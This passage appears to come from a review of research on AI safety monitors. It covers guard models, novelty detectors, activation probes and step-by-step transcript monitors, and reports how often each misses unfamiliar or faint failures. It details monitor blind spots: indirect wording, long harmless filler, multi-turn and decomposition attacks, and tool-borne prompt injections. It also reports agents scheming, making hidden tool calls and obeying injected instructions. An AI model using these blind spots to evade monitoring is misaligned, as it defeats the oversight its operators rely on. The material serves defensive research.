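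Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their five scores, hoping that the scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations. The scores were highly correlated, and the ensemble's average recall on unfamiliar failures was 29.5%, slightly below that of a single guard model. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of harmless conversations, so the threshold rises too.

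No other group appears to have repeated these tests. In May 2026 the project's public page, the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, listed only the methods from the paper. For the guard model with Mahalanobis distance, the page gives a recall of 17.4% on missing tools, while the paper gives 2.7%. The page does not explain the difference. By either figure, the monitor misses more than four in five of these conversations.

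*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites the MAAD benchmark, on which Mahalanobis distance was the strongest basic method overall across seven kinds of failure. This is weak support because the two benchmarks are similar and may be related. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that novelty detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none did so on every task.

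### Are a guard model's activations the right place to look?

*Position* argues that novelty detectors built from supervised classifiers measure the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. If a picture of an airplane shares some of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog. A guard model could likewise discard the information that makes a new failure unusual, because it never needed that information to separate the safe and unsafe examples in its training data. Feng and colleagues accept that activations can lose such distinctions, and suggest this is why many of their test sets look so similar to the training data in the guard model's activations.

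However, their comparison supports the opposite practical advice. The detector worked better on the guard model's last-token activations than on those of the original language model, which had not learned to classify safety. This may be because the original model's activations also vary with topic, style and many other things unrelated to harm. That variation would hide a real difference, as in the earlier example of a distance score in 100 dimensions.

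Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this noise in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Similar inputs tend to share a small set of active features, so the detector can ignore all but 1% to 2% of the total. Chen and colleagues report near-optimal detection, but only when the methods could use 1% unfamiliar data for calibration. A developer would have no such data for a failure that nobody had foreseen.

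### False alarms on harmless novelty

The combined monitor that flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations used Mahalanobis distance. If 2% of a service's harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as these conversations, the overall false-positive rate would be about 3%, three times the rate the reviewers had planned for.

Perplexity was less affected, flagging 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. Feng and colleagues also asked an instruction-tuned language model how certain it was about each conversation's safety. Adding this uncertainty score to the guard model raised average recall on unfamiliar failures from 31.3% to 34.0% and flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, the fewest of any method that improved recall.

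Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to estimate the Mahalanobis detector's mean and covariance. The false-positive rate on Swahili dropped to 7.6%, while average recall on the unsafe test sets stayed the same.

A few examples can have a large effect because the covariance is very sensitive to extreme points. Suppose that 10,000 safe conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and that Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance from 1 to about 21, so the next Swahili conversation is about 22 standard deviations away instead of 100.

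A harmful conversation in Swahili would also become less novel, so detecting it would then depend mostly on the guard model, whose recall in Swahili is unknown. The repair works only for harmless novelty that reviewers have already noticed and checked.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result across languages. A novelty detector trained only on safe English text worked in more than 14 languages without retraining, and the paper reports up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. The detector compares prompts by meaning, so a harmless question and its translation may register as similar. The tests cover toxicity, hate speech and jailbreaks, where the problem is usually evident from the prompt itself. In a conversation with a hidden tool call, the prompt is harmless and only the assistant's actions are wrong.

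### Larger guard models

The table shows average recall on the seven unfamiliar failures for all six sizes of MOOD's guard models, since one could object that the models are too small. The averages are recalculated without the familiar set.

| Language model | Guard model alone | With both novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |
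| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |

On average, guard models improved slowly as they got larger. In the Qwen family, a model 21 times as large had average recall 7 percentage points higher. The smallest Qwen model with novelty detectors slightly outperformed the largest without them. If the trend continued, another 21-fold increase, to nearly 700 billion parameters, would raise the guard model's average recall to only about 36%. Three sizes are too few for a reliable forecast, but these results are no reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem soon.

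The averages also hide failures that did not improve with model size. The guard model's recall on insecure code was 0.0% at all six sizes. On scheming, the smallest Qwen model caught 35.8%, the middle one 19.1% and the largest 24.8%.

With novelty detectors, the largest Gemma model did worse than the middle one. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained it poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. Better settings might raise its recall, so any conclusion about scale from the Gemma results is uncertain.

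### More varied training

Commercial guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and that variety might teach them to recognise new kinds. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the held-out failures into training. But some of the failures resemble each other, so a guard model trained on hidden tool calls may do better on missing tools because both involve tools, not because it has learned anything general about misbehaviour.

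For each failure, the researchers therefore compared two ways of using the other six. In the "union" condition, they trained six separate guard models, each on the original data plus one other failure, and counted a conversation as detected if any of the six flagged it. In the "all-but-one" condition, they trained a single guard model on the original data plus all six. Both conditions benefit when one of the other failures resembles the tested one, but only the all-but-one model can learn something from seeing them together. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

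| Tested failure | Original training | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

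The all-but-one model clearly beat the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, but did about as well or worse on the other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some new failures but not reliably, and that developers should not depend on it alone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the all-but-one model. Each of the six guard models in the union may flag a different 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the union could flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model is limited to 1%. If both had the same false-positive rate, the union would do worse and the benefit of mixing failures in training would look larger.

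Varied training also raised recall by more than novelty detection did. With Gemma 2 9B, training on all but one kind of failure raised average recall by about 20 percentage points, compared with 8 for the two novelty detectors. Varied training had the higher average for all six language models. Some, but not all, of this gain came from similarities between failures. Adding only jailbreaks to the training data raised Gemma 2 9B's recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 20.8%, although the two have little in common on the surface.

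Novelty detection has the advantage of needing no examples of new failures. A developer could use both methods, but Feng and colleagues give no results for a monitor that combines them. Neither method detected insecure code well, and the best all-but-one model, built on Gemma 2 27B, caught 10.2% of it. More varied training can also lower recall, which fell from 72.0% to 68.6% for the smallest Gemma model on controlling responses.

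*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports better generalisation. A small guard model still classified most prompts correctly on risk topics left out of its training. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. But a new topic is a smaller change than a new kind of failure. A request for help with an unfamiliar crime still resembles other requests for help with crimes, whereas a hidden tool call contains no harmful request. High accuracy at the model's usual threshold is also easier to achieve than high recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

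### Describing the failure in words

A developer who can describe a failure may not need training examples of it. Feng and colleagues tested this idea by giving an instruction-tuned language model a set of written principles and asking it to rate how well each conversation followed them, from 0 to 100. With Gemma 2 9B, this method caught only 50.1% of familiar unsafe conversations and 13.6% of unfamiliar ones on average. But it caught 14.7% of the hidden tool calls, more than any other method reported for that model without extra training data.

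With the other five language models, recall on every test set was exactly 0.0%, probably because too many safe conversations tied at the worst possible rating. The same problem stopped some gravitational-wave networks from detecting any signal.

A model trained to give graded probabilities avoids such ties. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text with a probability. They asked it whether a conversation showed a named failure, such as sycophancy, deception or prompt injection, and gave it no training examples. Its median AUC across 31 benchmarks was 0.886.

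In the model of two bell curves, that AUC corresponds to a recall of only about 27% at a false-positive rate of 1%, close to what MOOD's guard model achieved on different failures. Jev's probabilities were too high or too low depending on the benchmark, so Guo and colleagues recommend using ten labelled examples to set the threshold for each failure. That is far fewer than training a guard model requires, but somebody still has to know the failure in advance to name it in the question and find the examples.

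The wording of the question made little difference, but the information Jev was given sometimes mattered much more. On a privacy benchmark, its AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.95 when the researchers supplied the list of secrets the assistant was supposed to protect. An ordinary monitor would not have that list. In such cases the evidence is missing from the text, so a better detector reading the same text could not recover it.

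### Unfamiliar or merely indirect

MOOD tests different kinds of failure but does not control for how obvious each one is. Sycophantic flattery fills a whole reply, while the flaw in insecure code may be a single line, so low recall on insecure code could be due to faintness as well as unfamiliarity. Tests of ready-made guard models on new prompts have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The new prompts were unfamiliar, but they also made the harm less explicit by presenting harmful requests in a professional context. Another guard model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 percentage points, so the drop is not always as large as Qwen3Guard's.

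In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) separated the two effects by changing only how openly a request states its aim. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Language models and human annotators checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Karne set each guard model's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts and used that threshold for all three versions.

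| Guard model | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

In the model of two bell curves, softer wording reduces Llama Guard 3's d from about 3.9 to 1.3. The subject of the request stays the same, so the drop comes from faintness, and it occurs even on harms that the guard models' developers had in mind.

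The chatbot that the guard models are supposed to protect has the same weakness. Gemma-4-31B, the main chatbot in the tests, answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. An indirect request may be milder and deserve an answer, so Karne had two language models grade the answers against the original request. The chatbot refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form, and for 297 of these, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

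Combining monitors helped little, as with MOOD's ensemble. The best single guard model missed 153 of those 344 requests. Seven monitors together, three of which read the chatbot's activations, missed 184 when Karne held their combined false-positive rate to 1%. Adding monitors that miss the same requests uses up the allowance for false alarms and catches few new cases.

An experiment on Qwen3Guard's activations shows why softer wording has such an effect. Karne calculated the average difference between the model's activations for blunt and indirect versions of the same request, then added that difference to its activations while it processed indirect requests. The share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. A difference calculated only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised the share nearly as much, so Qwen3Guard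 had evidently learned to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm.

Training could correct much of this. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request, and recall on unseen requests that the chatbot would answer rose from 24% to 98%. Training on the same requests without the extra versions raised it only to 42%. The model trained on all three versions also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests at every level of explicitness to the training data reduced these false alarms but lowered recall to 89%. Recall also improved on benchmarks that were not used in training.

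When a guard model flags too much, developers often train it on "hard negatives", harmless requests that sound dangerous. When Karne did this, the gains on the other benchmarks disappeared because the model learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign that a request was safe.

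## Activation probes on longer and less familiar inputs

A guard model has to read every conversation a second time, which takes a lot of computing power for a service that handles millions of them. An activation probe avoids most of this extra work by reusing numbers the monitored model has already computed. However, probes work less well on inputs much longer than their training examples and on prompts from unfamiliar sources.

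A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight and adds the results to get the token's score. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token has 4,096 activations at each layer, so the probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. A second model of the same size would need about 16 billion operations per token, two for each parameter, or roughly two million times as many.

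The probe then has to combine the token scores into one result. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this. The probe can use only the last token, whose activations can carry information from all the text before it. It can average the scores of all tokens, which also lets researchers check which words raised the score. Or it can be an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others. A fourth option is to use only the highest token score.

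### One harmful token in a long text

The choice matters most when the evidence is a small part of a long text. Suppose each harmless token's score is an independent draw from N(0,1), and a harmful text contains one token whose score comes from N(4,1). The threshold allows false alarms on 1% of harmless texts of the same length.

| Tokens in the text | Recall with the average | Recall with the maximum | Threshold for the maximum |
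|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 23% | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 6% | 5.6 |

With n tokens, the harmful one raises the average by 4/n, while the average of harmless scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Their ratio, d = 4/√n, is 0.4 for 100 tokens and 0.04 for 10,000. Averaging over more tokens therefore dilutes the signal until recall is no better than the false-positive rate. The perplexity score in MOOD missed hidden tool calls for the same reason.

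Taking the maximum does not dilute the harmful token's score, but every extra harmless token adds another chance of a high score. To keep false alarms at 1% in texts of n tokens, the threshold t has to satisfy Φ(t)ⁿ = 0.99, so it rises slowly with n. To keep recall at 61%, the harmful token would need a mean score of about 5 in a text of 10,000 tokens and 6 in a text of a million. With averaging, it would need about 260 and 2,600.

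A threshold set on short texts fails on long ones if developers don't adjust it. When the probe uses the maximum score, a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate on 100-token texts gives a 63% rate on 10,000-token texts. When it uses the average score, it flags practically no long texts, harmful or harmless.

These figures only illustrate the effect, because they treat token scores as independent, while real neighbouring tokens share a context. Dilution also occurs in practice. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of using a language model's activations to detect false statements in its answers. On one model, taking the maximum over tokens gave an AUC 8.1 points higher than taking the average for answers of up to 256 tokens, and 12.1 points higher for answers of up to 1,024.

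Guard models that read the text themselves have a similar weakness. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that the attention six guard models gave to an unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as harmless filler grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. When the researchers replaced the filler with copies of the unsafe passage, attention to it rose, so the filler, not the length, caused the drop.

### Gemini probes and very long prompts

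Researchers at Google DeepMind encountered this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probes use activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the prompts sent to it. Harmful requests are hard to detect because attackers and programmers ask for similar things. Someone who asks how to find a flaw in a program may want to exploit it or to fix it.

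The training set had only 3,175 examples, almost all of them short, and 41 of the examples were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The harmless test prompts came from a different Google product than the harmless training prompts. The tests also included conversations that became malicious over several turns, and legitimate security questions, such as how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach got in.

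The largest change was in length. The researchers combined short requests with whole code repositories, and the resulting harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, they placed the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts alone, treating a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a miss. These are some of the results:

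| Monitor | How it combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | Maximum for each head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | Maximum for each head | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
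| Rolling attention probe | Highest weighted average of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | Weighted average | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | None | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The simple averaging probe caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of long ones. It also flagged very few long harmless prompts, as expected from the worked example when the threshold is set on short texts.

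An attention probe should be able to ignore the filler, since it can give the harmful request more weight. Its score is

Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ),

where yⱼ is a processed version of token j's activations, v·yⱼ is the token's score and exp(q·yⱼ) is its weight. The vectors q and v are learned, and a probe can add up the results of several such pairs, called heads. But the weights of all the tokens share one denominator. If a harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it receives 91% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, 9% in a text of 10,000 and 0.1% in a text of a million. In the Gemini test, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

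### Better ways to combine token scores

Kramár and colleagues tried a design they call MultiMax, which adds together each head's highest token score. It missed almost no long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of them. Long prompts have more tokens that could score high, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for them.

Their preferred design is a compromise between the average and the maximum. It calculates a weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

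score = max over t of [Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ],

where the sums cover the 10 tokens ending at position t, vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is its weight. Text outside the window cannot dilute the evidence inside it, and a single odd token has less influence than it would on a plain maximum.

The window helps because a harmful request usually consists of several words in a row. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains 10 consecutive harmful tokens with a mean score of only 1.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the average over the whole text and the highest single score would each catch fewer than 2% of such texts, while the highest 10-token average would catch about half.

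This rolling attention probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. Based on the reported percentages, the test probably contained about 231 long attacks, so the probe missed about 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 14. This sample is large enough to show a large improvement over the averaging probe, but differences of a few percentage points between the better monitors may be due to chance. The researchers also selected this probe after comparing the designs on the test data, so its results are somewhat optimistic.

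They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found several that also took maxima over tokens. The final probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. The search used some long prompts to compare designs, so long inputs were not entirely new to the final probe.

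Attacks that developed over several turns remained difficult to detect. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of them, compared with 36% for the ordinary attention probe and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that used the highest moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The malicious purpose of a multi-turn attack emerges gradually, so there may be no 10-token window that contains enough evidence.

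### Training on long prompts and asking a language model

The most direct remedy is to train the probe on long prompts. This reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the design can handle long inputs if it is trained on them. However, training cost 22 times as much. The activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the researchers had to move them in and out continually. The rolling attention probe got most of the benefit without this expense.

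Choosing among random starting points helped much less than choosing a better design. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation prompts. This lowered their overall error measure by 0.8 percentage points on average, with a median of 0.3, while replacing the averaging probe with the best design lowered it by about 4 points. For many designs, one of the other 99 versions would have done much better on the test, but it did not score best on the validation prompts, which were all short.

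In a cascade, the probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides the cases in between. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their margins of error overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. The study gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

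A cascade can only correct the probe's mistakes on inputs that the probe passes to the language model. If the probe scores a fifth of attacks low enough to clear them immediately, the cascade's recall cannot exceed 80%, however good the language model is. The averaging probe would have cleared nearly all the long attacks this way. A cascade therefore suits faint events better than unfamiliar ones, which can receive any score.

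When the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper language model, as the monitor, it missed 55% of the long attacks, many more than the rolling attention probe did.

### Probes that learn how harmful prompts are written

A probe can miss a harmful request in a long prompt even if it would detect the same request alone. It can also fail on short prompts if it has learned something other than harmfulness. This is a particular risk when all the harmful training examples come from one source, because the probe may learn that source's writing style. Most probe training data are synthetic, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), so the source is often a single program.

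In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the last token's activations in seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

The researchers then tested the probes on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests that were absent from training. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of these requests. They also flagged 5% to 21% of harmless prompts from Dolly, another unfamiliar dataset. Probes built on larger models were not reliably better, and some probes did worse than random guessing. One built on Gemma 3 27B flagged 21% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 17% of the harmful ones in HarmBench.

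Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar datasets, so scoring well on them didn't require understanding harm.

They then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of test prompts while keeping the grammar and length, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for instance. Probes trained on the original datasets flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but at most 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probes had therefore learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

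When the researchers asked three of the language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The models therefore had the information needed for a correct verdict, but the probes had not learned to extract it from the activations.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Two training datasets make shortcuts unusually easy. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The harmful prompts included direct requests, attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails and web pages. Fomin trained a linear probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

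| Language model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

In the model of two bell curves, Llama's drop from 0.996 to 0.912 would reduce recall from 92% to 34% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The average hides large differences between datasets. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 99% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use tools, but only 43% of the requests in HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 17% of ordinary office emails from Enron. Results also varied between language models. A probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

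A possible cause is that many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could predict a prompt's label by detecting its source. A classifier trained to identify the source from the activations was right 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, by an average of 12.5 percentage points when the dataset was held out.

Removing clues to a prompt's source did not solve the problem. Fomin identified the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best revealed the source and removed them. Recall rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, and average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that reveal the source seem to overlap with those that reveal harm. Six other standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight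 in training, also failed to close the gap.

Even with this loss, probes can be worth using. Fomin's probe caught 53% of indirect prompt injections from held-out datasets, at a threshold that flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard caught 27% of the injections and flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. On openly harmful requests, which Llama Guard was trained to detect, it caught 97% and the probe caught 65%.

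### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Language models can often judge whether an input is harmful when asked, so a probe might work better if it reads their activations just after that question. David and Fomin (2026) tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate* by following the user's message with a 29-token instruction to begin the response by labelling the input malicious or benign. The model processes the instruction but does not write an answer. The probe reads the activations at the instruction's last token, and the system then discards the instruction so that it cannot affect the reply to the user.

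David and Fomin used 13 datasets, nine of which contained harmful prompts, and again held out one dataset at a time. The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B. To find out why, they tried an instruction to label the input A or B, without saying what the letters meant. This raised the AUC by almost as much on Llama and Gemma, but adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean had no significant effect on Llama.

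However, the meaning of the labels mattered at a strict threshold. The table gives average recall on the nine held-out datasets at a 1% false-positive rate, calculated from the published results for each dataset.

| Language model | No instruction | "A" or "B" | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |

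On Llama, the two instructions raised the AUC by nearly the same amount, but one raised recall by 20 points and the other lowered it by 8.

Recall also remained uneven. With the malicious-or-benign instruction, the Llama probe caught 94% of AdvBench but 32% of Mosscap, a set of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. The Gemma probe caught 4% of Mosscap, and the Qwen probe caught 0.5%, below the false-positive rate. The Qwen probe had caught 15% without the instruction.

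In Gemma, the classification instruction may help with unfamiliar prompts by aligning the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts across sources. For each source of harmful prompts, David and Fomin calculated the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Without the instruction, the directions for different sources had an average cosine of 0.18, or an angle of about 80 degrees. With it, the cosine was 0.90, or about 26 degrees. For an event 3 units from the centre in the earlier linear model, that change would raise recall at a false-positive rate of 1% from about 4% to 65%. Better alignment cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama's directions were already well aligned and its probe still improved.

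Probes that combine scores from many tokens, including attention and MultiMax probes, also benefited. Averaged over five added texts, their AUC rose by 0.4 to 4.5 points, depending on the probe and the language model. Even the irrelevant fact often produced much of this gain. David and Fomin did not report these probes' recall at a 1% false-positive rate. All the prompts were chat messages, with no long documents or records of tool use.

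### From prompts to agents

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an AI agent in AgentDojo, an environment where tools sometimes return text containing an attacker's hidden instruction. The probe read the agent's activations just after it received such a text and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The agent tried each task ten times, and Gao set the threshold so that no more than 5% of tasks should have a false alarm on any of their safe attempts.

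Repeated attempts raise the threshold a probe needs, just as extra tokens do when the probe takes the maximum score across tokens. If each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. To keep that chance at 5%, each attempt needs a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

One of the probes had an AUC of 0.922 across individual attempts. If the scores of safe and unsafe attempts followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 29% of unsafe attempts at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. In the test, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once. The sample is small, slightly below Gao's planned minimum of 40, but the 95% upper bound on recall is still only about 8%.

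The thresholds did not transfer well to new tasks either. Two other probes had thresholds intended to give false alarms on 10% of tasks, but they gave them on 19% and 20%. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. A second agent benchmark had only 23 such tasks, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold for it.

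## Monitors that read agent transcripts step by step

Gao's probes checked for danger at one moment, just after the agent read a tool's output, but many harmful courses of action have no single moment when the danger appears. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to send its user's team a summary of customer feedback. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves the material to a working file and sends it through an external email service. A reviewer who saw each step separately might approve them all, but together they leak raw customer data in the message.

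Whether a leak is faint or conspicuous can depend on whether the monitor sees the earlier steps. Suppose every leak involves reading a confidential file and then sending an external email, while 20% of harmless transcripts contain such an email and only 1% contain both steps. If a monitor sees only the emails and they all look ordinary, it can't tell the leaks from the rest. To keep its false-positive rate at 1%, it could flag only one email in twenty, so it would catch 5% of leaks. A monitor that also sees the file being read could flag every transcript with both steps, which would catch every leak at the same false-positive rate.

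### Design choices

A monitor can read the agent's latest message, the whole transcript so far, or selected parts of it. In extract-and-evaluate, one call to a language model picks out quotes relevant to how suspicious the agent's behavior is, and a second call scores those quotes without seeing the rest of the transcript. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which monitors often did better when they saw less text.

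Developers also have to decide how often the monitor scores the transcript. Scoring after every message can allow the agent to be stopped in time, but frequent scoring needs a stricter threshold, as repeated attempts did with Gao's probes. It also takes more compute if the monitor rereads the whole transcript each time. For a transcript of 100 messages, the monitor would process 5,050 messages instead of 100.

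A running record lets the monitor accumulate weak evidence without rereading the transcript. Pramod and colleagues mention an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that were simply given more history missed it, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it.

Finally, a monitor can estimate whether anything in the conversation shows malicious intent, or it can score only the agent's action, using the conversation as context. The two methods give different answers when a transcript contains an attacker's instruction that the agent ignores.

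### Seventeen monitors and two threats

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations, none of which kept a running record, on about 6,200 transcripts. The transcripts cover decomposition attacks, which split a harmful goal into small requests, and prompt injections that arrive through a tool. The researchers took the requests and the injected instructions from existing benchmarks. The language model Gemma 4 26B wrote most of the agent's messages and made up the results of the agent's tool calls.

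The harmless comparison set for decomposition attacks was 583 ordinary multi-step tasks. For injections, it was 947 transcripts in which the agent receives the attacker's instruction, refuses it and finishes the user's task.

The researchers also marked a window in each harmful transcript during which a flag is useful. It opens when the agent first commits to a harmful act and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. An earlier flag interrupts work that may still be harmless, and a later one can't prevent the harm. The window is typically 10 messages long for decomposition attacks and 2 for injections.

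The table gives results for four monitors, all using Gemma 4 26B with different prompts. Recall counts a flag at any point in the transcript, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. "In window" is the share whose first flag fell inside the window.

| Monitor reads | Monitor judges | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | In window | Injection: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | Action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
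| Transcript so far | Text | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Transcript so far | Action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracted quotes | Action | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The text-based monitor did best on decomposition attacks but little better than guessing on injections, where it flagged 63% of harmless transcripts even at its strictest threshold. This is largely because transcripts in which the agent refuses the attacker's instruction count as harmless. They still contain the instruction, so a monitor that looks for malicious text gives them high scores too. A company that wanted to count attempted attacks would consider many of those flags correct, but the monitor is little help in stopping agents that obey. Judging the agent's action instead of the text raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.99.

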